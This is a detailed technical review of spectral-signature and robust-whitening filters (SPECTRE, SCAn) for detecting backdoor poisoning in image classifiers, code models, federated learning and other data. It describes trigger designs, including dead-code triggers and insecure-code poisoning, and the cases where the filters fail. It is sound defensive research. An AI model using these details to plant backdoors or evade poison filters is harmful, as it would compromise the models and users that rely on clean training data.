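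τᵢ = h̃ᵢᵀ Q h̃ᵢ / Tr(Q), where Q = exp(α(Σ̃ − I) / (‖Σ̃‖ − 1)).

Here I is the identity matrix, ‖Σ̃‖ is the largest variance in any direction, and Tr(Q) is the sum of Q's diagonal entries. The exponential is a matrix exponential, which acts separately on each eigenvector of Σ̃. A direction with variance λ gets the weight

exp(α(λ − 1) / (‖Σ̃‖ − 1)),

so the score is a weighted average of the image's squared coordinates. The top direction has weight e^α, and a direction with a variance of 1, as expected for clean data, has weight 1.

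When α = 0, every weight is 1, so Q is the identity matrix, Tr(Q) is k, and the score is |h̃ᵢ|²/k, where |h̃ᵢ|² is the squared length of the representation. As α increases, the weight of the top direction v grows relative to the others. At α = ∞ the score is (v·h̃ᵢ)², which is the original filter's score computed on whitened data.

Hayase and colleagues use α = 4, which gives the top direction a weight of about 55. In the two-dimensional example, this is 98% of the total. If there were 99 ordinary directions instead of one, the top direction would have 36% of the weight. They compared five values of α by counting how many poisoned images the filter missed:

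| Attack | α = 0 | α = 2 | α = 4 | α = 8 | α = ∞ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One pixel, 500 poisoned images | 3 | 0 | 0 | 6 | 118 |
| Two pixels, 250 poisoned images | 69 | 40 | 30 | 49 | 97 |
| Three pixels, 62 poisoned images | 22 | 8 | 5 | 5 | 5 |

In the first attack, the poisoned images varied widely in many directions, and the top direction was 36° from the line between the two groups' centres. Scoring by the top direction alone missed 118 poisoned images, while scoring by length worked well. In the third attack, only the top direction was useful, and scoring by length diluted its signal with ordinary variation from all the other directions. An intermediate α did well in both attacks.

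### Choosing k and the target label

No fixed value of k suits every attack. In a label-consistent attack with 500 images blended by a generative network, SPECTRE worked only when k was at most about 55. At larger k, the projection included directions in which the clean images had too many extreme values for the covariance estimate to be reliable. In a two-pixel attack with 31 poisoned images, k had to be at least about 85 because the signature lay in a direction with little variance.

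The defender can't tell which k finds the most poison, so SPECTRE uses an indirect measure. For each k, it runs the whole procedure and sets aside the images it would discard. It uses the covariance of the remaining images to whiten the entire class, including those set aside, and averages the quantum entropy scores. It chooses the k with the highest average.

This works because removing the poisoned images makes the covariance of the rest close to that of clean images, so the poisoned images stand out when they are added back. The average score equals a weighted average of the variances in each direction. In the two-dimensional example, it is about 2.7 if the defender has removed exactly the poisoned points, but only about 1.5 if the defender has instead removed the 7.5% of points that lie farthest out horizontally.

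Hayase and colleagues compared this rule with fixed values of k and with the best k for each attack, which they could find because they knew which images were poisoned.

| Choice of k | Average share of poison removed | Lowest share in any attack |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 76.5% | 0.0% |
| 100 | 86.8% | 4.0% |
| Highest average score | 98.2% | 87.1% |
| Best possible k | 98.6% | 90.3% |

SPECTRE finds the target label the same way. It calculates the highest average score for each class and picks the class with the largest. This identified the right class in every attack that had succeeded more than 33% of the time. The defender then has to discard images from only one of the ten classes.

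However, the rule always picks exactly one class, even when the data is clean. If an attacker planted two backdoors with different target labels, one would remain unless the defender repeated the procedure.

### Results on CIFAR-10

The next table shows how many poisoned images SPECTRE removed in attacks that used trucks labelled as deer and in label-consistent attacks that used altered pictures of deer.

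| Attack | 500 added | 250 added | 125 added | 62 added | 31 added | 15 added |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One pixel | 500 | 249 | 122 | 59 | 30 | 0 |
| Two pixels | 495 | 237 | 118 | 59 | 25 | 0 |
| Three pixels | 486 | 241 | 122 | 57 | 0 | 0 |
| One periodic pattern | 493 | 249 | 123 | 62 | 28 | 0 |
| Two periodic patterns | 499 | 248 | 124 | 61 | 0 | 0 |
| Label-consistent, limit on total change | 500 | 250 | 125 | 62 | 31 | 0 |
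| Label-consistent, limit on each pixel | 500 | 250 | 125 | 62 | 31 | 0 |
| Label-consistent, generated blend | 500 | 250 | 125 | 62 | 0 | 0 |

SPECTRE removed at least 91% of the poisoned images in every pixel or periodic attack that used 62 or more of them. After retraining, none of these attacks succeeded more than 0.4% of the time. The original filter had eliminated the backdoor in only one of the fifteen attacks that used at least 125 poisoned images.

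SPECTRE found none of the poisoned images when there were only 15, and none in three of the attacks with 31. These failures did little harm on these classes, because none of the missed attacks had succeeded more than 6% of the time even without the defense.

The nine other pairs of classes were harder. With a single pixel as the trigger, SPECTRE still removed at least 493 poisoned images when there were 500, and at least 118 when there were 125. After retraining, the attack's success rate was below 3% for eight of the pairs. It was about 7% for dogs labelled as cats, which may be because an ordinary network tends to confuse dogs with cats, since only a handful of poisoned images remained.

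With three pixels and 125 poisoned images, SPECTRE removed at least 108 in four of the nine pairs, but only 47 and 27 in two others, and at most one in the remaining three. When the poisoned images were dogs labelled as cats, it removed one, and the attack succeeded 67% of the time after retraining. SPECTRE could also fail when there was more poison. When 500 planes were labelled as trucks, it removed 374, and the remaining 126 were enough for the attack to succeed 58% of the time. These results undercut the paper's conclusion that the defence succeeded in every regime tested.

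### What each step contributes

Hayase and colleagues also ran two other versions of SPECTRE, one without whitening and one that whitened by the covariance of the mixture. Both versions kept the quantum entropy score and the rule for choosing k. The table shows how many poisoned images each version removed in six of the eighteen attacks.

| Attack | No whitening | Whitening by the mixture | Robust whitening |
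|---|---|---|---|
| One pixel, 125 poisoned images | 0 | 51 | 124 |
| Three pixels, 500 | 153 | 336 | 490 |
| Two periodic patterns, 500 | 457 | 407 | 493 |
| Two periodic patterns, 125 | 0 | 0 | 124 |
| Label-consistent, limit on total change, 125 | 1 | 125 | 125 |
| Label-consistent, generated blend, 250 | 246 | 239 | 250 |

The first row shows the clearest progression, from 0 to 51 to 124. (The paper's main results give 122 for the same attack, which doesn't affect the comparison.) Robust whitening did at least as well as the alternatives in all eighteen attacks, and it helped most when there was little poison.

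Some of SPECTRE's advantage comes from using more than one direction. Against two periodic patterns with 500 poisoned images, the original filter removed 176, and SPECTRE without whitening removed 457. Against the generated blends, they removed 47 and 246.

Whitening by the mixture makes the variance equal in every direction, but it still found 51 images, probably because it leaves the poisoned points farther from the centre than most clean ones, so their length still partly distinguishes them. In the two-dimensional example, the average squared length after this kind of whitening is 13.4 for a poisoned point and 1.4 for a clean one.

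That gap of 12 is easy to see in two dimensions but hard to see in many. Adding 98 ordinary directions raises the average squared length of a clean point to about 99, with a standard deviation of 14, so the two groups overlap heavily. Length can therefore expose a strong signature in a few dimensions, but detecting a weak one requires the right direction.

### What the mathematics guarantees

The guarantee for the robust estimator assumes Gaussian clean data and at least on the order of k²/ε² images. With 250 poisoned images among 5,250 and k = 20, this is about 176,000 images, before constants and logarithmic factors. SPECTRE worked in the experiments with about a thirtieth of that number, so the guarantee motivates the method but doesn't explain its success on CIFAR-10.

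The 2021 paper also had no theorem about finding poison. Wang, Hayase and colleagues (2022), in *Towards a Defense Against Backdoor Attacks in Continual Federated Learning*, supplied one. They assume that the clean and poisoned representations each follow a Gaussian distribution, and they measure the mean shift after whitening by the clean covariance. If Σ is that covariance, the whitened shift is

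ρ = |Σ^(−1/2) Δ|.

In the two-dimensional example, ρ is 6, even though the shift is only 0.6 times the largest clean standard deviation. The theorem requires ρ to be at least a constant times √(log(1/ε) + ξ), where ξ is the largest variance of the poisoned images in any direction after whitening. When this condition holds, with probability at least 9/10 the filter reduces the poison fraction from ε to at most a constant times a chosen power of ε, such as ε³.

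Unlike in the 2018 lemma, variation unrelated to the trigger doesn't raise the shift this condition requires, because whitening cancels it. The required shift also grows much more slowly as the poison becomes scarcer. Going from 250 to 125 poisoned images multiplies it by at most about 1.1, compared with 1.4 under the lemma. Whitening allows this because the error in the estimated covariance is proportional to ε log(1/ε), while the shift adds variance ε(1−ε)ρ². Both shrink when there is less poison, so the signature stays visible if ρ is large enough.

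The theorem needs even more data than the estimator does, on the order of k²/ε³, or about 3.7 million images for the same case. Its constants are unspecified, so we can't use it to determine whether a shift of 6 is enough. The proof also covers only the top-direction score, α = ∞, which did badly in two of the three attacks in the comparison of scores.

Another assumption is that ξ is below 1, which means the poisoned images vary less than the clean ones in every direction. The one-pixel attack with 500 poisoned images broke this assumption because the poisoned images varied more than the clean ones in many directions, but SPECTRE still removed all 500.

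### When the defender has to guess ε

SPECTRE uses the assumed number of poisoned images to estimate the covariance, choose k and the target label, and set the removal budget. In the experiments, Hayase and colleagues supplied the true number. They tested the budget separately on three pixel attacks and found that, once the defender had discarded as many images as there were poisoned ones, discarding more made little difference. The poisoned images therefore ranked near the top, but this test didn't measure how good the ranking would be if the covariance estimate had used the wrong number.

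SPECTRE can also lower accuracy when the data turns out to be clean. Qi and colleagues found that running it on unpoisoned CIFAR-10 and retraining reduced accuracy from 94.1% to 92.0%, a slightly smaller drop than the original filter caused.

### Filtering again and again

Wang and colleagues' theorem came from work on federated learning, in which a central server trains a model with many clients who keep their data to themselves, so the server can't inspect individual images. In one version of the defence, each client sends the average representation of its images with the target label, and SPECTRE looks for outliers among the clients. Each round involved only 50 clients, and k was 32, so these experiments were also far from meeting the theorem's conditions.

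SPECTRE on its own failed over long training runs. When 15% of the clients in each round were malicious, the attack eventually succeeded 99% of the time on handwritten digits and 76% of the time on CIFAR-10. Wang and colleagues call the cause backdoor leakage. The filter lets a few malicious clients through each round, and their contributions add up over hundreds or thousands of rounds. In ordinary training, the defender filters a fixed dataset once, but here new poison arrives every round.

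Their solution keeps SPECTRE but limits how long the poison can accumulate. The server trains one model on all clients and a second, from scratch, on only the clients that pass the filter. It stops training the second model early, before that model learns the backdoor. When the first model predicts the target label, the server uses the second model's prediction instead. With 15% malicious clients, this reduced the attack's success rate to 0.7% on the digits and 1.4% on CIFAR-10.

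### Later evaluations

SPECTRE has had mixed results in independent tests. Qi and colleagues found that it reduced the success rate of a patch attack on CIFAR-10 from 100% to 0.8%, and of an attack that blends a faint pattern into the whole image from 93.5% to 2.4%. The original filter reduced these rates to 0.6% and 7.3%, so whitening helped only with the blended pattern. In *ASSET* (2023), seven attacks still succeeded 50.9% of the time on average after SPECTRE filtered the data, though three of them succeeded at least 99.8% of the time and three at most 14%.

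In *Backdoor Attacks Against Dataset Distillation*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2023) tested SPECTRE on distilled data. Dataset distillation compresses a large dataset into a few synthetic images, ten per class by default in their experiments. Their attacker runs the distillation and keeps adjusting the trigger so it survives the compression. They gave SPECTRE the target class and equal numbers of clean and poisoned images, so guessing would be right half the time.

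| Dataset | Accuracy in four settings |
|---|---|
| SVHN (house numbers) | 100%, 50%, 100%, 70% |
| Fashion-MNIST (clothing) | 60%, 60%, 90%, 50% |
| CIFAR-10 | 80%, 70%, 50%, 40% |
| STL10 (photographs) | 20%, 50%, 40%, 50% |

Liu and colleagues fairly conclude that SPECTRE is not a reliable defence against their attack. But their test is weak evidence of how SPECTRE performs against ordinary poisoning, because it breaks two of the method's basic assumptions. A handful of images is too few to estimate a covariance, and when half of the images are poisoned, no robust estimator can determine which half is clean.

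The same problem may affect the most recent comparison. Yang, Huang and colleagues (*SCR*, 2026) ran twelve attacks on CIFAR-10 and nine on CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes of 500 training images each. They gave SPECTRE the target class and the number of poisoned images, but their own method still found a larger share of the poisoned images on average on both datasets.

In most of these attacks, the poison made up 1% or 5% of the whole dataset. On CIFAR-100, relabelling 1% of the images adds about 500 to a class that has only 500 clean ones, and relabelling 5% makes the poisoned images a large majority. SPECTRE needs no trusted images, but it depends on most of the images in the class being clean. Otherwise, its robust estimator would describe the poison and treat the clean images as outliers. The averages don't show how much this affected SPECTRE. Yang and colleagues avoid the problem by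 giving their own method 30 trusted images per class, and it found more than 99.5% of the poison on both datasets.

Whitening also depends on the trigger shifting the representations. Tajalli, Berendsen and colleagues (2026) measured how far ten attacks separated triggered from clean representations in *Quiet Triggers, Loud Footprints*. The separation was large for patches and blended patterns, varied for faint distortions such as warping, and was small for attacks designed to avoid it. Robust whitening can recover a signature hidden by natural variation, but if the triggered and clean representations overlap in every direction, rescaling won't separate them.

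## Using the filter on code models and other kinds of data

The experiments described so far mostly used image classifiers. These suit the filter because each training image has one of a few class labels, so the defender can search one class at a time, and because a late layer of the network provides a single vector for the whole image. Models that write text often have neither advantage. In a dataset for describing computer code, for instance, nearly every function has its own description, and the network computes a separate vector for each token, a short piece of text such as a word or a bracket.

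Without class labels, the defender can treat the whole training set as one group, but poisoned examples then make up a smaller fraction of the group, and differences between kinds of example add to the variance. With 500 poisoned images in CIFAR-10, a trigger would have to shift their representations about 2.9 times as far to add as much variance to the whole dataset as to the target class alone. The one advantage is that the defender applies the removal budget once instead of once per class, and so discards many fewer clean examples.

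### Scoring along several directions

Ramakrishnan and Albarghouthi (2020), in *Backdoors in Neural Models of Source Code*, adapted the filter to models that predict a function's name from its body. They trained these models on about 490,000 Java functions or 408,000 Python functions. Their triggers were dead code, which has no effect on what a program does. A fixed trigger is the same line in every poisoned function. It prints "fail" if a random number is below zero, which never happens. A grammatical trigger is generated at random from a set of rules, so it varies from function to function. Compilers often remove dead code, but they can miss triggers like these. Clang, for example, doesn't recognise that sin(x) < −2 is always false, even at its highest optimisation level.

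Some of the attacks made the model predict the name "create entry" for every triggered function. Others made it put "new" in front of the correct name, so the poisoned examples had different outputs and sorting the data by output would not have put them in one group.

A code trigger changes the structure of a program, so its effect may spread over several directions in the representation. Ramakrishnan and Albarghouthi therefore score each example by its distance from the mean along the top k singular directions together:

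s(x) = √[(v₁·(R(x) − R̂))² + … + (vₖ·(R(x) − R̂))²]

With k = 1, this gives the same ranking as the original score. In several attacks, the filter found few poisoned examples with k = 1 and far more with a larger k, although the improvement was not steady. The value k = 10 was chosen as a compromise between the amount of computation and performance.

This score does not rescale the directions as SPECTRE does, so the directions with the most natural variation still count the most. In the two-dimensional whitening example, the clean points had a variance of 100 horizontally and 1 vertically, and the poisoned points lay 6 units higher. With k = 2, the squared score averages about 101 for a clean point and 133 for a poisoned one. But if the points are normally distributed, horizontal position alone gives the squared score a standard deviation of about 141, which hides most of the difference.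 Extra directions therefore help most when the signature has nearly as much variance as the directions ranked above it.

### Choosing one vector for a whole program

The defender also has to choose a vector to represent each program. Ramakrishnan and Albarghouthi found that simple choices, such as token counts, did not separate poisoned examples from clean ones. They had more success with two kinds of vector from inside the trained network.

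One representation is the output of the encoder, the part of the network that processes the input. The other is a set of context vectors, which the network computes as it generates its answer. For each word of the answer, an attention mechanism forms a weighted average of the encoded input, with the most weight on the parts relevant to that word. Each function therefore has several context vectors, and the filter gives the function the score of its most extreme vector.

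Whether it was better to score the encoder output or the context vectors depended on the model. Seq2seq reads code as a sequence of tokens, and its encoder output is the network's state at the end of the sequence. Scoring this output removed at least 97% of the poisoned examples in 14 of 16 attacks. Code2seq reads paths through a tree of the program's structure, and its encoder output is the average over all the paths. Scoring this average removed at most 32% of the poisoned examples in each of eight attacks. Scoring the context vectors instead removed at least 93% in the six attacks with a poison fraction of 5% or 10%.

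Averaging probably dilutes the trigger. If a trigger shifts 10 of 100 path vectors by the same amount, the average of all 100 moves only a tenth as far, and the variance added by the shift is a hundredth as large. Attention can avoid this by putting most of its weight on the paths that contain the trigger.

Even for one model, neither the encoder output nor the context vectors always worked best. In one attack on seq2seq with Java code, the filter found 48% of the poison using the encoder output and 99.8% using the context vectors. In another attack, with the same poison fraction but a grammatical trigger instead of a fixed one, it found 98.6% using the encoder output and 6.7% using the context vectors. As with the choice of layer in an image network, the defender has no direct way to tell which representation is working.

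Small amounts of poison were again harder to find. At a poison fraction of 1%, filtering by scores computed from code2seq's context vectors removed 64.5% of the examples with a fixed trigger and 34.2% of those with a grammatical trigger. After retraining, both attacks still succeeded about 90% of the time.

### How many directions to use

Later studies of code models often copied k = 10. Le, Le-Cong and colleagues (2025), in *Optimizing Spectral Signature in Code Backdoor Detection*, tested whether this value suits newer models and attacks. They used CodeBERT and CodeT5, two transformer models pretrained on code, to write short summaries of Python functions. They tested fixed triggers, grammatical triggers and adaptive triggers, which depend on the surrounding code. Every poisoned function had the same summary, "This function is load from the disk safely." Before filtering, all the attacks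 succeeded 100% of the time, even when only 1% of the training data was poisoned.

Le and colleagues tested every combination of seven values of k, two models to supply the representations, two removal budgets (10% and 15% of the data), three triggers, and three poison fractions, for a total of 252 settings. This took 1,260 hours on A100 graphics processors, or about five hours per setting. The largest k was 50, still a small part of the representation. For comparison, *Towards Generalized and Stealthy Watermarking for Generative Code Models* (2025) represents each code sample with 768 numbers from the last hidden state of CodeT5.

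The next table shows the average attack success rate after filtering and retraining, with 95% confidence intervals.

| Poison fraction | k = 1, 2 or 3 | k = 10, 15, 20 or 50 |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 97.8% ± 3.2 | 10.8% ± 6.8 |
| 5% | 75.9% ± 11.7 | 82.2% ± 10.4 |
| 10% | 90.1% ± 7.9 | 91.7% ± 6.4 |

The difference at 1% fits the covariance formula, since the signature of so little poison can easily rank below the top three directions.

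Le and colleagues conclude that a small k is better against heavier poisoning. This is plausible, because the signature should then be among the top directions, and extra directions would add mostly noise. But the intervals at 5% and 10% poisoning overlap widely, and at 10% the attack usually still worked whichever k they used.

The removal budget complicates comparisons between the rows. Discarding 10% or 15% of the data removes 10 or 15 times as many examples as were poisoned when the poison fraction is 1%, but only 1 or 1.5 times as many when it is 10%, so the filter had far more room for error at 1%. Across all settings, the average success rate was 78.4% with the smaller budget and 67.3% with the larger one. The quality of the summaries changed by only about one point on BLEU, a 100-point measure of how closely a text matches a reference.

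The published success rates also suggest that the tests used few triggered functions. At a poison fraction of 5%, for example, two of the rates for the fixed trigger are 28.07% and 98.25%, which match 16 and 56 successes out of 57. At 10%, the rates for the adaptive trigger are consistent with a total of 95 triggered functions. The test data contained triggered functions in the same proportion as the training data, so there may have been only about ten of them at 1%. The gap between 97.8% and 10.8% is too large and consistent to dismiss, but the individual results at 1% are imprecise.

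Le and colleagues also compared the two models as sources of representations. The success rate in that comparison averages 89% over both models and all three triggers. It averages 73% in each of the comparisons by k and by removal budget, although all three comparisons are supposed to cover the same 252 settings. The conclusion that CodeBERT works better against fixed and grammatical triggers, and CodeT5 against adaptive ones, is therefore uncertain.

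### Settings chosen with the answer known

For each combination of trigger and poison fraction, Le and colleagues compared the usual setting (k = 10 and a removal budget of 1.5 times the poison fraction) with the best of the 28 settings they tried.

| Trigger and poison fraction | Success with the usual setting | Success with the best setting |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed, 1% | 0% | 0% |
| Fixed, 5% | 98.3% | 28.1% |
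| Fixed, 10% | 100% | 42.1% |
| Grammatical, 1% | 0% | 0% |
| Grammatical, 5% | 100% | 4.3% |
| Grammatical, 10% | 100% | 99.0% |
| Adaptive, 1% | 0% | 0% |
| Adaptive, 5% | 0% | 0% |
| Adaptive, 10% | 39.0% | 13.7% |

They report that the usual setting was not the best in six of the nine cases, and that in those six the best setting lowered the success rate by an average of 41.67 percentage points more than the usual one. In one of the six, both settings brought the rate to zero. The average difference in the other five was 50 points.

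A defender could not have chosen these settings, because Le and colleagues identified them by retraining the model and testing it with the attacker's trigger. Picking the lowest of 28 results from a small test set also makes the improvement look larger than it would be on new data.

They suggest choosing k according to the poison fraction. A high fraction could show up as unusually good test scores if the defender's test data came from the same contaminated source, because a backdoored model reproduces the attacker's summary exactly. In their experiments, BLEU on poisoned test data rose from 17.7 for a clean model to about 26 with 10% poison, but was between 17.4 and 19.5 with 1%. On clean test data, the scores barely changed.

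The attack was also easy to notice by other means. At a poison fraction of 1%, one function in a hundred had the same ungrammatical summary, so a defender could have found the poison by counting duplicate summaries. An attack that adds a word to each correct answer, like the one that puts "new" in front of a function's name, would be harder to find this way.

Le and colleagues also found that, with CodeBERT's representations and adaptive triggers, the poisoned functions that escaped the filter were longer than those it caught, averaging 164 tokens against 126 at a poison fraction of 5%. With CodeT5, the functions that escaped were shorter, averaging 44 tokens against 59. This suggests that the scores partly reflect ordinary properties of the code, such as its length, and that the two models represent these properties differently.

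### A newer code model

Le and colleagues ran a smaller test on the 1.5-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5-Coder, with a poison fraction of 1%. They compared k = 10 with k = 50, which they chose by assuming that the defender knew the poison fraction.

| Trigger | Success after filtering, k = 10 | Success after filtering, k = 50 |
|---|---|---|
| Adaptive | 25% | 12.5% |
| Grammatical | 100% | 50% |
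| Fixed | 100% | 100% |

The larger k helped against two of the triggers, but the filter did much worse than in the main experiments, where k = 10 stopped all three attacks at this poison fraction. The figures are all multiples of one eighth, so the difference for the adaptive trigger could come from a single test function.

### Why the share of poison removed can mislead

Retraining a model to test every filter setting takes a lot of compute, so researchers often judge a filter by its recall, the share of poisoned examples it removes. High recall does not guarantee that the backdoor is gone. The next table shows four attacks on code2seq from Ramakrishnan and Albarghouthi's experiments. The number of poisoned examples left follows from the dataset size and the recall.

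| Attack | Recall | Poisoned examples left (calculated) | Success before filtering | Success after retraining |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always "create entry", fixed trigger, 5% | 96.9% | 800 | 97.4% | 2.2% |
| Always "create entry", grammatical trigger, 5% | 96.0% | 1,030 | 96.9% | 31.6% |
| Add "new", fixed trigger, 10% | 97.7% | 1,250 | 65.8% | 20.3% |
| Add "new", grammatical trigger, 10% | 97.6% | 1,310 | 59.0% | 0.1% |

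The filter had almost the same recall on the last two attacks and left similar numbers of poisoned examples, yet one backdoor survived and the other disappeared. The two triggers may need different amounts of poison. As with images, results can also vary between training runs when barely enough poison remains to implant the backdoor.

Recall is especially misleading when the amount of poison varies. Let r be the recall and b the share of the whole dataset that the filter discards. The share of poison in the remaining data is then

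q = ε(1 − r)/(1 − b).

If the filter discards 15% of the data and finds 90% of the poison, q is about 0.12% when ε is 1% and 1.2% when ε is 10%. The recall is the same, but the second dataset contains ten times as much poison. Even a small remainder can be enough to implant a backdoor, as with the language models that learned one from a near-constant number of documents.

Le and colleagues propose using the negative predictive value instead, the share of the remaining examples that are clean, or 1 − q. They used Spearman's rank correlation, where 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no relationship, to measure how well each metric ranked the filter settings by the outcome after retraining. Across all settings, the correlation was 0.31 for recall and 0.76 for the negative predictive value.

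Some of this advantage may come from the poison fraction alone. At 1% poison, 99% of the data is clean before the filter removes anything. At 10% poison, a filter that discards 15% of the data has to remove more than 91% of the poison to leave the remaining data 99% clean. All the settings at 1% therefore tend to score higher on this metric than those at 10%. The attacks were also easier to stop at 1%.

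The negative predictive value also did much better than recall among settings with the same poison fraction, which is puzzling. With ε fixed, q depends only on recall and the removal budget, and switching between the two budgets changes the denominator only from 0.90 to 0.85. The two metrics should therefore rank the settings almost identically. Yet at a poison fraction of 5%, the correlation was −0.05 for recall and 0.57 for the negative predictive value. The definitions don't explain such a large gap, so an error in the calculation is possible.

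The metric also doesn't reflect differences between triggers. With the best settings at a poison fraction of 5% and a budget of 15%, the remaining data contained 0.33% poison with the adaptive trigger, and the attack succeeded 0% of the time. The figures were 0.31% and 4% with the grammatical trigger, and 0.17% and 28% with the fixed one, so the backdoor was strongest where the least poison remained. On Qwen2.5-Coder with the grammatical trigger, the negative predictive value was 99.9568% for both values of k, so about 4% of the poisoned examples survived each time, but the attack success rates were 100% and 50%.

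Calculating either metric requires knowing which examples are poisoned. Researchers who poisoned the data themselves can use the negative predictive value to compare filters without retraining the model, but a defender who doesn't know which examples are poisoned cannot use it to choose a setting.

### Poisoned code without a trigger

*Detecting Stealthy Data Poisoning Attacks in AI Code Generators*, from August 2025, covers a harder case. The models turn a plain-English description into Python code. The attacker leaves the description unchanged but replaces the secure code with code that does the same job and has a security flaw, so that the model will write insecure code when it receives similar requests. This is not a backdoor in the usual sense, because no trigger activates it.

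The experiments applied the filter to the encoder outputs of three models. An encoder output represents the description, which the attacker hasn't changed, so it contains little evidence of the poisoning. The filter could at best detect that the attacker had favoured certain kinds of description.

The published figures imply that the filter flagged about 10% of the examples each time, so it could find at most half of the poisoned examples when the poison fraction was 20%. Flagging a random 10% would give a recall of 10% and a precision (the share of flagged examples that are poisoned) equal to the poison fraction.

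| Model and poison fraction | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| CodeT5+, 5% | 14% | 28% |
| CodeT5+, 20% | 50% | 25% |
| AST-T5, 5% | 7% | 8% |
| AST-T5, 20% | 25% | 12% |
| CodeBERT, 5% | 5% | 10% |
| CodeBERT, 20% | 3% | 2% |

The filter did better than chance with CodeT5+ and about as well as chance with AST-T5. With CodeBERT, it matched chance at 5% poison and did much worse than chance at 20%. Semgrep, a program that searches code for known security flaws, found 62% of the poison at 20% poison, with a precision of 80%. Semgrep had an advantage because it examined the code that the attacker had changed.

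### Examples in a prompt

A language model can also learn a task from a few examples in its prompt, without any change to its weights. *From Theory to Practice* (2025) adapts the spectral filter to such examples, using social media texts about health. A separate, smaller language model turns each example into a vector. The method rescales each coordinate of these vectors to the same variance, then looks for outliers along the leading singular directions.

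Unlike the network in the original method, the model that supplies the vectors was not trained on the poisoned examples, so the filter can only detect differences that this model already represents, such as unusual wording. Rescaling each number in a vector separately is also weaker than whitening, because it doesn't remove the correlations between the numbers.

### Tables and image generators

The filter has also done badly on tabular data, such as census and banking records. In *CatBack*, Tajalli, Koffas and Picek (2025) tested it on five such datasets with a poison fraction of 2%. They gave the filter this fraction and used the usual removal budget, but it still failed in more than 75% of cases. It did best on bank marketing records, the smallest dataset. The attack used a trigger optimised to keep the altered rows close to common values. The filter could detect some simpler triggers from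 earlier work, so the failures don't show that it is unsuited to tabular data in general.

The evidence on image generators is weaker still. In *VagueGAN*, Faisal and Jhuma (2025) poisoned 30% of the inputs and used the filter to flag the top 10%. They report a precision of 30% and a recall of 10.5%, which is no better than chance. They trained the generator largely on a single image.

### Suspicious examples as training material

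In federated learning, clients can run the filter on their own data. *SCRUB-FL*, from June 2026, uses spectral scores computed by clients to help remove a backdoor after training, without deleting any data. Each client flags images whose projection on the top singular direction of their class is more than 1.5 standard deviations above average. It also divides each class into two clusters and flags the smaller one. It then trains a small generative network to imitate the flagged images, and sends that network to the server with its usual model update.

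The server averages the clients' generators and uses the averaged generator to produce 1,000 artificial images. It trains the finished classifier to assign equal probability to every class on these images, which should break the link between the trigger and the target label. It also trains the classifier on 500 clean, correctly labeled images to preserve accuracy.

In the experiments, between 20% and 40% of the clients were malicious. The average attack success rate fell from 98.4% without any defence to 4.0% on CIFAR-10, and from 99.1% to 3.9% on GTSRB. Accuracy on ordinary images fell by about 4 percentage points on CIFAR-10 and 5 on GTSRB.

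The contribution of the spectral scores is less clear. On CIFAR-10, leaving them out raised the average success rate from 4.0% to 5.8% and lowered accuracy from 77.9% to 70.7%. Leaving out the clustering instead raised the success rate to 5.3% and lowered accuracy to 77.0%. The comparison doesn't include a version that left out both, so it doesn't show how much of the improvement came simply from further training on 500 clean images.

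There are also reasons to doubt that the flagged images were mostly poisoned. The published score is not squared, so the filter may flag images from the wrong end of the ranking. Each malicious client poisoned 30% of its data. If the target class would otherwise make up a tenth of that client's images, three quarters of the images with the target label would be poisoned, and the smaller cluster would probably contain the clean ones.

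## When poisoned examples do not form a distinct group

All of these filters detect a group of examples that differs from the rest of its class. Rescaling the data cannot help if the poisoned examples overlap with the clean ones, or if the group that differs is clean.

### Triggers that work for only one class

An ordinary trigger tends to work whatever else an image shows. In *Demon in the Variant*, Tang, Wang and colleagues (2019) put a small box on 200 pictures of one kind of German traffic sign and labeled them all as another sign. The trained network assigned the target label to 99.6% of triggered images from the source class, but also to 54.6% of triggered images across all classes. When the researchers put the box on random images that belonged to no class, the network assigned the target label to 98.7% of them. The box alone was enough to produce the target label, so it must have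 dominated the representation.

A source-specific trigger changes the label only of images from a chosen class. A face-recognition system might mistake one employee wearing the trigger for the chief executive, but still recognise anyone else wearing it. To learn this rule, the network has to use both the trigger and the identity of the person in the picture. The representations of poisoned images therefore keep much of their ordinary content and have a smaller component in common than they otherwise would. In one such attack on the traffic signs, the trigger worked on 97% of images from the source class and 12.1% of images from other classes.

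Tang and colleagues plotted the target class along the two directions in which its representations varied most. The clean and poisoned images formed separate groups with an ordinary trigger but overlapped with a source-specific one. They conclude that spectral signatures also fail against source-specific triggers, but they publish no result for the spectral filter and say only that it resembles another method that failed. The overlap in the plot doesn't prove that the filter fails, because Hayase and colleagues found poisoned images that overlapped with clean ones in the two leading directions but separated in others.

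### Comparing each class with the others

Tang and colleagues built a detector called the Statistical Contamination Analyzer, or SCAn, which uses information from all classes to judge each one. It treats every representation as a sum:

r = μ + e

Here μ is the identity, which is the same for every image in a class, and e is the variation, such as lighting or pose. SCAn assumes that the variation has the same distribution in every class. Different people smile in much the same way, so a defender can learn from some faces how a smile changes a representation and apply this to other faces.

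The defender estimates S, the covariance of the variation, from a small set of clean images. The estimation uses expectation-maximisation, which alternates between splitting each representation into identity and variation and recalculating the covariance of each part. A clean class should have a single identity vector μ, while a poisoned class should have two, μ₁ for the clean images and μ₂ for the poisoned ones, with the same variation around each.

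To look for two groups in a class, SCAn first divides the images at random and estimates an identity vector for each half. It then calculates the direction

v = S⁻¹(μ₁ − μ₂)

and reassigns each image according to which side of the midpoint it falls on along v. It repeats these steps until the groups stop changing.

Multiplying by S⁻¹ gives less weight to directions in which images of every class vary. SPECTRE also whitens by a clean covariance, but SCAn estimates it from clean images of all classes. SCAn therefore still separates the groups along a single direction. Its success against source-specific triggers suggests that the poisoned images differed from the clean ones in a direction that the two-dimensional plot didn't show.

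A likelihood ratio test then compares how well one group and two groups explain the class. The test statistic is

J = Σ [(r − μ)ᵀS⁻¹(r − μ) − (r − μ_g)ᵀS⁻¹(r − μ_g)]

where the sum runs over all images in the class and μ_g is the identity vector of the image's own group. J measures how much the total squared distance, after whitening, falls when two centres replace one. If SCAn finds exactly the clean and poisoned groups and uses their averages as centres, J equals nε(1−ε)ρ², where n is the number of images in the class and ρ is the whitened mean shift. This is n times the variance that the shift adds in the covariance formula.

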